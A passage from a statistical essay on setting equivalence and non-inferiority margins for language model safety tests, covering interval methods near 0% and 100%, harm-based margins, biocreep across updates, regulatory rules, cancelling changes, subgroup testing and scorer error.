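Kadadekar (2026), in *Speculative Decoding at Temperature Zero*, required a comparison to pass an ordinary equivalence test at ±3 points and to have a Cohen's h below 0.1. Kadadekar describes the h cutoff as about 5 points for a model that starts at 50% and under 3 points between 80% and 98%. The second figure is too low near 80%, where an h of 0.1 allows a fall of about 4.1 points. The same h allows a fall of about 2.4 points from 95% and 1.6 from 98%.

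Kadadekar set the cutoff at about four times the largest h in the refusal tests, which was 0.024, and then used it to judge the same data. Kadadekar acknowledges the circularity and recommends that later users adopt 0.2, which he calls conservative, until independent data exist. For an equivalence claim, 0.2 is the less cautious choice because a wider cutoff is easier to meet. From a starting refusal rate of 99%, an h of 0.2 would let harmful answers rise from 1% to 4%, about the same as a fixed margin of 3 points.

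### The FDA's stepped margins

A simpler remedy is to keep the margin in points but narrow it in steps as the starting rate approaches 100%. The FDA once did this for trials of new antibiotics. Its 1992 guidance set a margin of 10 points when the better drug cured at least 90% of patients, 15 points for cure rates of 80% to 89%, and 20 points for 70% to 79%. At the lowest cure rate in each band, treatment failures could rise from 10% to 20%, from 20% to 35%, or from 30% to 50%. Failures could therefore grow by a factor of 1.7 to 2, a narrower range than a single 15-point margin would have allowed.

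The agency dropped the steps in the early 2000s. A cure rate does not show how many cures the antibiotic caused, and many sinus and ear infections clear up without antibiotics. For such illnesses, a margin of 10 or 20 points could exceed the standard drug's entire benefit. The scheme also based the margin on the trial's own cure rates, so chance could move a result into a more lenient step.

With language models, a developer can easily avoid the second fault by selecting the step from an earlier test of the old model, before running the comparison. Suppose the margin is ±3 percentage points for refusal rates below 95%, ±1 for rates from 95% to 99%, and ±0.3 for rates above 99%. These steps are easy to explain, but a model with a refusal rate of 94.9% gets a margin three times as wide as one with a rate of 95.1%. An odds ratio avoids these jumps, although fewer readers will know what it means.

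The first problem is harder to fix, because a high refusal rate may come from prompts that almost any model would refuse, and a relative margin doesn't make those prompts more informative.

### What a relative margin costs

Relative margins require many more prompts as models get safer. If a model refuses 99% of harmful prompts and the change alters 1% of its results, the sample-size formula given earlier requires about 2,400 prompts for a margin of 0.6 points, compared with about 95 for ±3 points. If the model refuses 99.9% and the change alters 0.1% of its results, the margin shrinks to 0.06 points and the formula requires about 24,000 prompts. The formula is only approximate when so few results change, but the test still needs ten times as many prompts when harmful answers and changed results are both a tenth as common.

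Existing tests are often far too small for this. Kadadekar's speculative-decoding study used 100 direct harmful requests, and one of its Qwen models refused 98 of them, so answering two more would have doubled the number of harmful answers.

In the attention-cache study's conversation tests, a result that looks acceptable in points is almost uninformative in relative terms. Across the two Llama models combined, unsafe final answers rose from 4 in 200 to 8 in 200 with the smaller cache. The 2-point rise has a 90% interval of roughly 0 to 4, so the pooled result would pass at ±5. Kadadekar calculated a pooled odds ratio of 2.06, with a 95% interval from 0.61 to 6.99, so the data are compatible with anything from a 39% fall in the odds of an unsafe answer to a sevenfold rise.

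On the main safety prompts, where about 27% of results were unsafe at baseline, the pooled odds ratio for all three models was 1.05 (interval 0.90 to 1.23). This result would pass an odds-ratio margin of 1.65, but the conversation result would not. Kadadekar's calculation does not account for the pairing of the answers, so a paired method would give somewhat different intervals.

### Why simple intervals fail near 0% and 100%

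The usual confidence interval extends the same distance on either side of the estimate, and its width depends on the variation in the sample. Both features cause problems near 0% and 100%. With the ordinary cache, Llama-3.2-1B gave a safe final answer in 97 of 100 conversations, and Kadadekar reports a 95% interval of 93.6% to 100.4%, which extends past the maximum possible rate of 100%. For Llama-3.2-3B, with 99 safe answers, the interval reaches 101%.

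Wilson's interval, which always stays between 0% and 100%, is better for a single rate. It runs from 91.5% to 99.0% for the first model and from 94.6% to 99.8% for the second. Both lower limits are below those from the usual method, so the usual method also makes the worst plausible case look too good. Banterhearts Research Lab used Wilson's method for its flip rates because many of its comparisons contained fewer than ten changes. However, an equivalence test needs an interval for the difference between two rates, and a single-rate interval cannot replace it.

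The interval fails completely when no result changes, because its width falls to zero. Kadadekar counted Llama-3.2-3B's results as equivalent on this basis, after none of its 100 conversations changed. But those results are still compatible with a true discordance rate of up to about 3%. At a rate of 2.95%, the chance of seeing no changes in 100 conversations is 0.9705¹⁰⁰, or 5%.

The statisticians Toshiro Tango and Robert Newcombe published better intervals for paired proportions in 1998. Tango's interval contains every value of the true difference that a test would not reject. The test recalculates the expected variation for each value instead of relying on the variation observed. When none of n results changes, Tango's 90% interval extends 2.71/(n + 2.71) on either side of zero. Newcombe's method combines the Wilson intervals for the two rates and adjusts for the pairing.

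For the 100 unchanged conversations, Tango's interval is about ±2.6 points and the version that Newcombe recommends is about ±3.05. The result therefore passes at ±3 with Tango's interval and narrowly fails with the other. It clearly fails at ±1 with both. An evaluator should name the method as well as the margin in advance, since the choice of method can decide a borderline case.

The choice of method also matters when a few results change, as in the conversation test on Llama-3.2-1B. The usual 90% interval includes a true fall in safety of up to 8.0 points, while Tango's includes one of up to 9.1. The model does not pass at ±5 with either method, but a developer using the interval to plan for the worst plausible case would plan for a larger fall with Tango's.

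Better intervals account only for chance variation among prompts like those in the test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions more broadly that observing no failures in alignment tests does not establish reliability across settings.

### Twenty-five passes out of 27

The speculative-decoding study handled unchanged results the opposite way. In speculative decoding, a small draft model proposes the next few words and a larger target model checks them, which is faster than having the large model write every word. Kadadekar tested whether a less safe draft model could make the final answers less safe. The target model always chose its most probable next word, so in principle the draft model should not have affected the answer.

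Kadadekar compared three target models from the Llama and Qwen families with and without a draft model. Of 27 comparisons on individual tasks, 25 passed at ±3 percentage points. The other two, on the multiple-choice benchmarks MMLU and ARC-Challenge, had a difference and standard error of exactly zero, which Kadadekar attributes to both versions scoring 100%. Kadadekar records these two as not passing but does not count them as failures.

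That explanation is hard to reconcile with the attention-cache study, where two of the same three target models scored between 52% and 74% on these benchmarks. More likely, no question's result changed, which makes the standard error in a paired test zero whatever the score. If so, the same lack of change counted as a pass in one study and a non-pass in the other. Tango's method would handle both cases without a special rule. With no changes in 285 MMLU questions, its interval is ±0.94 points, which passes even at ±1. With no changes in 200 ARC questions, the interval is ±1.3 points, which passes at ±3.

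The study's best evidence comes from comparing outputs directly, without an equivalence test. Kadadekar trained a draft model to prefer harmful answers, which cut its own refusal rate on harmful requests from 93% to 2%. The Llama target model produced exactly the same text with this draft model as with the ordinary one in all 4,006 samples.

Some of the other passes are doubtful. Kadadekar repeated the comparisons with a different 16-bit number format and reports that all nine safety results passed at ±3. Three of them had changed by 2.3, 2.4 and 2.7 points, so an interval around each could extend less than one point further before crossing the margin. The reported rates suggest that Kadadekar pooled seven runs, giving about 350 answers for each of the first two results and 840 for the third. Even if every answer counted as separate evidence and all the answers that changed did so in the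 same direction, the smallest margins these results could pass under the ordinary interval rule would be about 3.6, 3.8 and 3.6 points, so all three fail at ±3.

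## Why should a safety-critical deployment use a tighter margin than a chat product?

A tighter margin makes sense when each extra harmful answer does more damage, and a harmful answer about medicine or law can do more damage than one in casual chat. But the number of harmful requests matters just as much, so a busy chat product can need a tighter margin than a small medical tool.

Kadadekar recommends margins of ±3 points for production chat and ±1 for safety-critical deployments, but gives no calculation behind them. In a separate table, Kadadekar lists medicine, law and government as safety-critical and advises operators in those fields to keep the 16-bit attention cache unless an independent test meets a stricter standard than the study's own ±3. The reason given is that an undetected loss of safety there would outweigh any gain in speed. This supports caution but doesn't explain why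 the margin should be 1 point.

### From tolerable harm to a margin

An operator can derive a margin by first deciding how much extra harm would be tolerable. Let N be the number of harmful requests the model receives in a year, m the margin as a proportion, and s the average harm from answering one such request. The most extra harm that the margin allows is then

extra harm = N × m × s

and the margin that keeps the harm within a chosen limit is

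m = tolerable extra harm / (N × s)

The value of s depends on how bad the outcome could be and how likely the answer is to cause it. An answer that repeats what any search engine would return adds little harm, even on an alarming subject.

If a deployment receives a million harmful requests a year, a margin of 1 percentage point allows the new model to answer up to 10,000 more of them than the old one. A margin of 3 points allows up to 30,000 more, and 5 points up to 50,000. A model that passes may answer far fewer additional requests than its margin allows, or none. An operator who would accept no more than 5,000 additional answers a year needs a margin of half a point.

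By the same formula, if Kadadekar's ±3 margin is right for a chat product, Kadadekar's ±1 margin is right for a deployment where N × s is three times as large and the operator tolerates the same total harm. N × s can differ between real deployments by factors of hundreds or thousands, so two fixed margins can't fit them all. Drug trials allow for a similar judgement. *Study Design Considerations for the Evaluation of Pancreatic Enzyme Replacement Therapy* states that the share of the standard drug's benefit that a new drug must keep depends on the context.

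### Total harm or risk per request?

Suppose a chat product receives a million harmful requests a year and a hospital tool receives 2,000, but each harmful answer from the hospital tool does ten times as much damage as one from the chat product. If both operators tolerate the same total damage, the hospital's margin can be 50 times as wide as the chat product's, for example 5 percentage points against 0.1, although the usual advice is to use a tighter margin for the safety-critical deployment.

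The usual advice is right if the operators instead limit the risk from each request. Only the severity of the harm then matters, not the number of requests, so the hospital's margin should be a tenth of the chat product's. A patient has good reason to prefer this second rule, since an injury is just as bad for the person harmed when the tool has few users. A public health official counting injuries across a country would care more about the first rule. An operator could calculate both margins and use the tighter one, which in this example would give the chat product a very tight margin because of its traffic.

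The "safety-critical" label can also lead an operator to set a margin on the wrong measure. A hospital tool may receive almost no requests for help with a crime, and its worst failures may be wrong doses or missed warnings. Even a tight margin on refusals of harmful requests would then do little to protect patients. The operator would do better to apply the formula to medical errors.

### Conversations about suicide

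Developers rarely publish how many sensitive requests their models receive. One exception is OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which estimates that 0.15% of ChatGPT users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. Çelebi (2025), in *OpenAI data reveals 0.15% of ChatGPT users express suicidal thoughts*, puts weekly users at more than 800 million, so about 1.2 million people a week would have such conversations.

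If each of these people received one reply that could go wrong, a 1-point fall in the share of acceptable replies would affect 12,000 people a week, a 3-point fall 36,000, and a 5-point fall 60,000. Kadadekar's recommendation would give ChatGPT the looser margin because it is a chat product.

To limit the increase to 100 people a week, OpenAI would need a margin of about 0.008 percentage points, which is too tight to test in practice. Even if a model change altered only 0.1% of results, an equivalence test at that margin would need over a million test conversations.

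The calculation assumes that a one-point change on the test means a one-point change among users, which is doubtful. OpenAI chooses test conversations that are likely to go wrong, and warns that the error rates do not represent ordinary traffic. Its October 2025 update raised the share of acceptable replies by 14 points (from 77% to 91%) on hard conversations about suicide and self-harm, and by 65 points (from 27% to 92%) on hard conversations about psychosis, mania and similar conditions. Yet OpenAI estimates that unacceptable replies in real traffic fell by 65% in both areas. To use the harm formula, an operator therefore needs either test prompts drawn from real traffic or an estimate of how changes on the test carry over to it.

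Other safeguards reduce the number of requests that depend on the changed model. According to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025), OpenAI had begun to send some conversations showing acute distress to its reasoning models, which apply its safety rules more consistently. If such a system redirected 90% of these conversations to an unchanged model, a 1-point loss in the everyday model would affect 1,200 people a week instead of 12,000, and the operator could justify a margin ten times as wide. The wider margin is justified only if the system also redirects the conversations where the everyday model fails. If both miss the distress in subtle messages, the redirected 90% may be conversations that the everyday model would have handled well anyway.

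### When a single failure is too many

Some outcomes are so severe that an operator would not accept even one more case. Suppose 10,000 people a year ask a model for help making a biological weapon. A margin of ±1 point allows up to 100 more answers, and even ±0.01 points allows one more. An equivalence test also measures only the change, so a new model can pass while failing as often as the old one. The operator therefore needs a limit on the new model's own failure rate for harms of this kind.

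The best possible result is no failures in n prompts. The highest failure rate p that is still compatible with this result, at the 95% level, is the rate at which n successes in a row would have a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

When p is small, the solution is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

| Prompts tested without a failure | Highest compatible failure rate | Answers this would allow in 10,000 requests |
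|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 300 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 30 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 3 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 0.1 |

One failure raises the limit to about 4.7/n, and two raise it to 6.3/n. In Kadadekar's conversation test, Llama-3.2-3B gave one unsafe final answer in 100 with either cache. The count was the same, but the model's true rate of unsafe answers could still be almost 5%.

The rule assumes that the test prompts are independent and resemble those the model will receive. Attackers try to find prompts that differ from those tested, rewording a request until something works. Even if their attempts were no more effective than the test prompts, a thousand tests without a failure couldn't rule out a failure rate of 3/n, or 0.3%. At that rate, someone who makes a thousand attempts has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. For such requests, the operator has to rely mainly on safeguards outside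 the model, such as separate filters and limits on repeated attempts.

### Lost refusals and needless ones

A rise in refusals is usually good on harmful prompts and bad on harmless ones, but an equivalence test with a symmetric margin applies the same limit to rises and falls.

The difference affects verdicts in Kadadekar's data. The next table covers 150 of the harmful requests, excluding the jailbreaks that put many examples before the request. The intervals are based on the published counts and are rough because the counts are small.

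| Model | Refusals lost | Refusals gained | Net change, points | 90% interval | Equivalence at ±5 | Non-inferiority at 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 3 | 9 | +4.0 | +0.2 to +7.8 | Fail | Pass |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 4 | 4 | 0.0 | −3.1 to +3.1 | Pass | Fail |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 13 | 0 | −8.7 | −12.4 to −4.9 | Fail | Fail |

The equivalence and non-inferiority tests give opposite results for the Llama models. Llama-3.2-1B fails the equivalence test only because it refused more harmful requests with the smaller cache, and it passes the non-inferiority test even at a 1-point margin. Llama-3.2-3B shows no net change, but 150 prompts are too few to rule out a loss of 3 points. An operator worried about harmful answers therefore has better evidence for the 1B model than for the 3B model.

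*Technical Report 138 v2* (2026), from the same project, suggests that serving changes tend to remove refusals. It tested how batch size affects three small models, and 16 of the 22 changes between refusal and compliance were lost refusals. If both directions were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would occur about 5% of the time. That figure overstates the evidence, because the study ran the same prompts at several batch sizes and one sensitive prompt could produce several of the changes. The study also chose prompts near the boundary between refusal and compliance. In the larger run before it, 26 of 44 safety changes were in the unsafe direction, a split that could easily occur by chance. The table above also shows that the same change can have opposite effects on different models.

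Separate margins make sense when a change in one direction does more harm than a change in the other, whichever is more common. A developer can run a non-inferiority test on each kind of prompt, for example allowing the refusal rate to fall by at most 1 point on harmful prompts and rise by at most 3 points on harmless ones. To claim that behaviour has not changed, the developer can set unequal bounds on the same prompts, such as −1 and +5 points, and the risk of a false pass stays at 5%.

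Dropping one of the bounds also reduces the number of prompts needed. With a discordance rate of 6.4% and no true change, a non-inferiority test with a 1-point margin needs about 4,000 prompts for 80% power, compared with 5,500 for an equivalence test.

The margin on harmless prompts can't always be loose, because harmless messages can far outnumber sensitive ones. OpenAI estimates that 0.05% of messages, or about 1 in 2,000, contain signs of suicidal thinking. If bad replies to these messages and needless refusals of all other messages both rose by 1 point, users would get about 2,000 more needless refusals for every additional bad reply. Equal margins would then make sense only if one bad reply did as much harm as 2,000 needless refusals. The actual number of refusals would be much smaller, because the harmless prompts in refusal tests are usually designed to resemble harmful ones, while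 most ordinary messages are in no danger of refusal.

A refusal can also be harmful. OpenAI trains its models to answer people in distress with care and direct them to crisis helplines, which a flat refusal would not do. For such conversations, the evaluator should score whether the reply was acceptable and apply the non-inferiority test to that score.

### Ten updates that each lose a point

A developer who compares each version only with the one before it can let a model become much less safe without any update failing its test. Suppose a model refuses 95% of harmful prompts, and each of ten updates lowers that rate by 1 point. If each test uses 2,000 fresh prompts and the two versions differ on 5% of them, each update has a 99% chance of passing at a ±3-point margin, and the chance that all ten pass is about 91%. The final model refuses 85%, so the share of harmful prompts it answers has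 tripled from 5% to 15%.

Medical researchers call this problem biocreep. *A victim of its own progress*, an article on migraine drugs, describes a case where drug B passes a non-inferiority test against drug A, and drug C then passes one against drug B. Nobody has compared C with A or with a placebo, so small losses can add up unnoticed. The article proposes basing the margin at least partly on the original placebo trials of the reference drug.

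Gladstone and Vach (2014), in *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation*, examined whether the margins in real trials were tight enough to keep out worse treatments. They collected 174 non-inferiority trials and simulated each one 10,000 times. In their middle scenario, 69% of the new treatments that entered trials were truly worse than the standard one. Among those that passed, an average of 52% were still worse. For the median trial, a treatment that passed had a 56% chance of being worse.

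These figures depend heavily on the assumed mix of treatments. When half of the new treatments were assumed to be worse, 36% of those that passed were worse. Gladstone and Vach also count any loss as degradation, even the small losses that a non-inferiority test is meant to allow. Their result still matters for models because many changes are made to make a model faster or cheaper to run. If most of those changes slightly reduce safety, most of the ones that pass will too. The median margin in trials with yes-or-no outcomes was 10 points, twice the loosest margin considered here.

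Errors that make two treatments look alike make it easier to accept a worse one by mistake. *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials* reports that if 10% of patients switch to the other group's treatment, the chance of wrongly accepting a worse treatment can rise from 2.5% to between 8% and 10%. In a refusal test, prompts that every version would refuse similarly hide differences between versions. If they make up half the test, a 4-point loss on the remaining prompts appears as a 2-point loss overall.

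Language model developers can prevent this by testing every new version against a fixed reference, such as the last version that went through a full safety assessment. In the example, the third update would be 3 points below the reference and would have at most a 5% chance of passing at ±3. *The DURATIONS randomised trial design* addresses a similar problem in finding the shortest effective course of a drug. Repeatedly replacing the standard course with the latest shorter one to pass can lead to biocreep, a gradual loss of effectiveness, so the paper recommends comparing all the lengths in one trial. A model developer can do the same by running the reference, the current version and the new one on the same prompts.

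The alternative is to divide the margin among the expected updates. If ten updates may lose 3 points in total, each gets a margin of 0.3 points, and each test needs 100 times as many prompts as a test at ±3. Testing against a fixed reference takes far fewer prompts, although the number grows as more answers differ from the reference after each update. The developer also has to keep the old version running, and an early update that uses up most of the margin leaves little for the rest. When little margin is left, the developer can restore the lost refusals through further training, or run a new full assessment and adopt a new reference.

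Monitoring after release needs the same care, because small losses can add up. Kadadekar advises operators to raise an alert when the refusal rate drops more than 3 points "from the FP16 baseline week-over-week", which could mean a drop from the original baseline or from the previous week. If the rate fell steadily by 1 point a week, an alert measured from the original baseline would trigger in the fourth week, while one measured from the previous week would never trigger.

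### What a very tight margin costs

A tight margin protects users only if the test can distinguish harmless changes from harmful ones. At ±1 percentage point, that takes thousands of prompts, and with fewer the result is usually inconclusive. Even a test with 80% power fails one in five harmless changes on average.

At this scale, small scoring errors also matter. In the batch-size research, *Technical Report 138 v2* found that 5 of 49 apparent changes in safety were false. All five came from one prompt, where the scoring program did not recognise a refusal written with a curly apostrophe. Even clinicians agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time when they judged ChatGPT's replies in sensitive conversations. Errors that affect both versions equally cancel out in the net change. But if the new version only phrases its refusals differently, scoring errors can produce an apparent change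 of one percentage point when safety has not changed.

A strict rule can also keep a worse model in service. OpenAI's October 2025 update improved its score on hard conversations about suicide by 14 points, so it would have failed an equivalence test on that score at ±1, ±3 or ±5 but passed a non-inferiority test. But if the operator also required proof that no other safety score had fallen by more than 1 point, one inconclusive result on a minor category could delay the improvement for everyone. An operator should weigh the harm such a delay would allow against the harm the margin is meant to prevent.

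Cost savings also matter. Kadadekar puts the usual throughput gain from the smaller cache at 1.6 to 2.1 times, which could let a clinic serve more patients on the same hardware. The advice that no such gain justifies the risk in medicine may be right for a particular clinic, but that depends on what patients would use if the tool were slower or unavailable.

A developer can test with fewer prompts by using a tight margin only for the worst harms. Suppose harmful requests are either mild or severe, and a 1-point loss does 27 times as much total harm in the severe category. If the discordance rate is 6.4% in both categories, testing the mild one at ±3 and the severe one at ±1 takes about 6,100 prompts in total. A single margin that allowed the same total harm would be ±1.07 and would take about 9,500.

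This split needs the fewest prompts for that amount of harm. The number of prompts grows with the square of the tightening, so the margins that minimize the total shrink only with the cube root of the harm. Kadadekar's threefold difference between ±3 and ±1 would therefore suit two categories in one product whose harms differ by a factor of 27, since the cube root of 27 is 3. This does not establish whether 3 points was right for the mild category.

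### What the rules ask when a model changes

Neither the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI nor the US Food and Drug Administration's summary of its guidance on AI medical devices gives a margin in percentage points.

Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, set out when a developer may treat a model as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The comparison applies separately to each major risk, such as help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks, and requires three things:

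- the developer foresees no materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm;
- the new model's benchmark scores are no higher than the reference model's, "within a negligible margin of error";
- the developer knows of no difference, including in safeguards, that could materially increase the risk.

The second condition is one-sided, like a non-inferiority test. It mainly concerns dangerous capabilities, where a lower score is safer, so a drop in refusals would matter mainly under the third condition. A developer who meets all three conditions for a given risk does not have to bring in independent evaluators for that risk.

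Developers must also allow for uncertainty with a "sufficiently wide safety margin". Widening this margin makes the requirement stricter, whereas widening an equivalence margin makes a test easier to pass. A developer who could tolerate a loss of 3 points and set aside 1 point for safety would have to show a loss of less than 2 points. Under the Code, developers choose both numbers.

The Code offers some protection against accumulated losses. A reference model must either have been on the market before the Code was published or have completed the full risk assessment. On that wording, a model that skipped parts of the assessment because it was similar to another model should not become the reference for the next one. If a reference model loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or complete the skipped parts of the assessment.

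A developer must also update its report to the EU's AI Office when a model's capabilities or tendencies change materially, for example through further training, new tools or more computing power for each answer. Under the Code, as reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the developer must complete the full assessment before releasing a deliberate change of this kind. Compression is not among the Code's examples, and whether it counts as a material change depends on how much it alters the model's behaviour. An equivalence test could help to establish this.

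Few developers have to follow these rules. The European Commission describes this part of the Code as relevant only to the few companies with the most advanced models, and the chairs who drafted it assumed there would be 5 to 15 such companies. An operator that runs a small open model with a compressed cache is outside its scope.

*The Model You Audit Is Not the Model You Ship* (Ferrara, 2026) points out that rules that rely on evaluations can let a developer evaluate a model at full precision and then release an untested compressed version. Ferrara proposes requiring every evaluation to name the configuration it covers. The label on a compressed model is not enough, because in the cases Ferrara examined it understated the compression by a factor of 3 to 14.

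The FDA's approach is closer to an equivalence test with a pre-specified margin. Under its *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), makers of AI medical devices can submit a plan for future changes along with the device. The plan describes the intended changes, how the company will develop and validate them, and their likely effects. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the company can make those changes without a new application each time.

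The plan also contains acceptance criteria, where a company could state an equivalence margin, the reference version and the number of test cases. The FDA would then review the margin before anyone had seen the results. According to Mondaq's *FDA issues guidance on AI for medical devices*, a company whose change does not meet the plan's criteria has to make a new submission, so it can't just widen the margin after a failed test.

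## What can a passed equivalence test conceal?

A model can pass an equivalence test on its refusal rate and still answer harmful prompts that it used to refuse. The test checks only the net change in the overall rate, so new refusals can offset lost ones, and a large loss in one category can have little effect if most other prompts are unchanged. The scorer may also miss part of a real drop in refusals.

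### Changes that cancel out

Many answers can change while a score stays almost the same. In Singh's 1,707 comparisons of compressed models with their originals, the median discordance rate (the share of questions that only one of the two models got right) was 12.0%, while the median net change in accuracy was 2.2 points, a ratio of 5.4. Newer compression methods changed about a third as many answers as older ones, but the ratio was 5.2 in both groups. The two models had the same accuracy in 145 comparisons, but in 128 of those they got different questions right. In the most extreme case, the compressed model lost 34 correct answers and gained 34 others on a set of 198 exam questions. McNemar's test detects no difference there because the gains and losses are equal, although a third of the results changed.

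Evaluators can't assume a ratio of about five elsewhere, because the ratio depends on how many answers change. If changes are equally likely in either direction, the net change is typically about the square root of the total. So 25 changes leave a net change of about 5, a ratio of five, and 2,500 changes leave about 50, a ratio of fifty. Many of Singh's comparisons used small sets of questions, where chance alone would produce a ratio near five. The comparisons are good evidence that compression changes many answers, but they don't show that those changes cancel out more than chance would predict.

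They also measure capability, so the discordance rates may not apply to refusals, but changes in opposite directions can still cancel out. When Llama-3.2-1B switched to the 8-bit attention cache, Kadadekar counted 17 safe answers that became unsafe and 16 unsafe answers that became safe, for a net change of less than half a percentage point.

In an accuracy test, one new wrong answer and one new right answer roughly cancel out. Changes in a refusal test may not, because a new refusal to write a fake sick note doesn't make up for a lost refusal to explain how to make a nerve agent.

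A high starting refusal rate limits how many lost refusals new ones can cancel, because new refusals can come only from harmful prompts that the old model answered. If it refused 99% of the harmful prompts, a net change of zero can conceal lost refusals on at most 1% of them. If it refused 58%, the limit is 42%. Cancellation is therefore a bigger concern for jailbreaks than for direct requests. On 120 jailbreaks that put many examples before the request, Qwen2.5-1.5B lost 15 refusals and gained 17 with the smaller cache.

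Singh recommends publishing the discordance rate beside the net change and releasing the individual answers so that others can check them. A developer can also set a separate limit on losses. Llama-3.2-1B lost 17 safe answers, or 3.3% of the prompts, with a one-sided 95% upper bound just under 5%. It would fail a 3% limit on losses, although it passes an equivalence test at ±3. The limit should allow for the few refusals that even an unchanged model may lose after a restart. Someone can also read the new answers to all 17 prompts and judge how harmful they are.

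A developer who compresses the same model again has to repeat these checks. Some compression methods use a sample of text to decide how to round the model's weights. Singh compared two such methods on eight combinations of model and benchmark, and in five of them, using a different random sample of text could change which method scored better.

### One average for many models and many harms

Averaging over several models can conceal large changes in each of them. In the scaffolding study, Gringras measured how often five models resisted agreeing with the user's opinion, first directly and then inside the map-reduce scaffold:

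| Model | Direct use | Map-reduce | Change, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49.0% | 32.2% | −16.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.6% | 30.4% | −4.2 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 32.2% | 33.4% | +1.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 42.5% | 45.8% | +3.3 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 11.0% | 29.8% | +18.8 |
| All five | 33.8% | 34.2% | +0.4 |

The pooled result passes an equivalence test at ±3 points, yet Opus lost about a third of its non-sycophantic answers. An operator runs one model, so the average over five models is a poor guide to what that operator's users will get. The pooled safety score for the multi-agent scaffold has the same problem. It passed at ±2 points, but it includes falls of 3.9 points in both GPT-5.2 and Mistral Large 2 and a rise of 3.8 points in Llama 4.

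Averaging over different kinds of prompts can be just as misleading. Map-reduce raised the average score on the refusal benchmark by 6.7 points, but Llama 4's refusal rate on harmful prompts fell from 94.4% to 83.2%. That is 14 more harmful answers, which 14 fewer needless refusals would cancel out in the benchmark's single combined score.

The attention-cache study may contain a similar loss. Qwen2.5-1.5B's overall safety score fell by 3.1 points, but its score on the 50 harmful requests from the JailbreakBench benchmark fell by 14 points, because it lost seven refusals and gained none. These 50 prompts were less than a tenth of the safety test, so a 14-point fall on them moves the overall score by only 1.4 points.

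Fifty prompts are too few to settle whether the smaller cache caused this fall. If changes were equally likely in either direction, seven changes would all go the same way about 1.6% of the time. Kadadekar examined 15 combinations of model and prompt set, and a split this uneven could have occurred by chance in any of them. The result on AdvBench, a set of 100 other direct harmful requests, makes chance a less likely explanation, because Qwen lost six refusals there and again gained none. Across both sets, a split of 13 to 0 would occur by chance about once in 4,000 times. Combining the sets after seeing the results weakens this evidence, but the evidence is still a strong reason to test Qwen again on several hundred direct requests.

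### When every subgroup must pass

A pooled test is enough if the developer cares only about the average, the test prompts match real traffic, and a harmful answer does about equal damage in every category. If the developer wants to claim that the model is as safe as before on self-harm, weapons and fraud individually, each category has to pass its own test. If the claim covers several models, each model also has to pass its own test.

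This requirement needs no correction for multiple testing. Suppose a developer wants to claim that none of ten categories changed by 3 points or more. If one of them did, the developer could make the claim only if that category wrongly passed its own test, which happens at most 5% of the time. Requiring the other nine to pass as well cannot raise that probability.

A correction for multiple tests is needed when a single pass is enough to support a claim. If all ten categories had really changed by 3 points, at least one would still pass about 40% of the time, assuming the tests are independent. A developer who advertised whichever categories passed would then often mislead users.

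Requiring every category to pass reduces power. If each of ten independent tests has an 80% chance of passing a harmless change, the chance that all ten pass is 11%. For that chance to reach 80%, each test needs about 98% power. With a discordance rate of 6.4%, no true change and a margin of ±3 points, that power requires about 1,100 prompts per category, or 11,000 in total, compared with 610 for a single pooled test. Dividing 610 prompts among ten categories would leave 61 in each, and no category with that discordance rate could pass, even with a margin of ±5 points.

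A less demanding rule would accept the model if the pooled result passes and no category shows a statistically significant loss. This rule will catch a collapse in one category. But it repeats the mistake of treating a nonsignificant result as evidence of no difference, and it is easiest to satisfy when the categories are small. A better compromise is to require separate passes for the few categories where a loss would do the most damage, and to publish the confidence intervals for the rest.

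The developer should name the categories before the test. When every category has to pass, a developer has an incentive to define a few broad ones, because each extra category is another chance to fail. A single "illegal activity" category could combine shoplifting with bomb-making and conceal a loss in either.

### How scoring errors shrink a real change

Errors in scoring usually make a change in the refusal rate look smaller than it is. Two figures describe how well a scorer works. Its sensitivity is the share of real refusals that it marks as refusals, and its specificity is the share of real compliances that it marks as compliances. Let *r* be the true refusal rate. The observed rate includes the refusals that the scorer recognises and the compliances that it mistakes for refusals:

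observed rate = sensitivity × *r* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *r*)

Collecting the terms that contain *r* gives:

observed rate = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × *r* + (1 − specificity)

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) uses this relation to estimate the true rate from a language model's scores. If the scorer makes the same errors on the old and the new model, the last term is the same for both and disappears when the evaluator subtracts one rate from the other:

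observed change = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × true change

With a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 80%, the factor is 0.7. If the true refusal rate falls from 95% to 90%, the observed rate falls from 86.5% to 83.0%, so a 5-point fall looks like a 3.5-point fall. The next table shows the true change that corresponds to an observed change of 1, 3 or 5 points.

| Sensitivity | Specificity | Factor | Observed 1 point | Observed 3 points | Observed 5 points |
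|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 99% | 0.98 | 1.0 | 3.1 | 5.1 |
| 95% | 90% | 0.85 | 1.2 | 3.5 | 5.9 |
| 90% | 80% | 0.70 | 1.4 | 4.3 | 7.1 |
| 75% | 75% | 0.50 | 2.0 | 6.0 | 10.0 |

A developer who tests at ±3 percentage points with the 90% and 80% scorer effectively uses a margin of ±4.3. *Beyond survivorship bias* (2026), a paper on drug discovery, derives the same relation and warns that ignoring such errors can make a test against a fixed threshold too lenient.

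Collecting more prompts makes this problem worse. Suppose the true refusal rate has fallen by exactly 3 points, the factor of 0.7 reduces the observed fall to 2.1 points, and the observed discordance rate is 6.4%. With 5,000 prompts, the model would pass at ±3 about 81% of the time instead of the intended 5%, because the extra prompts narrow the interval around 2.1 points rather than 3.

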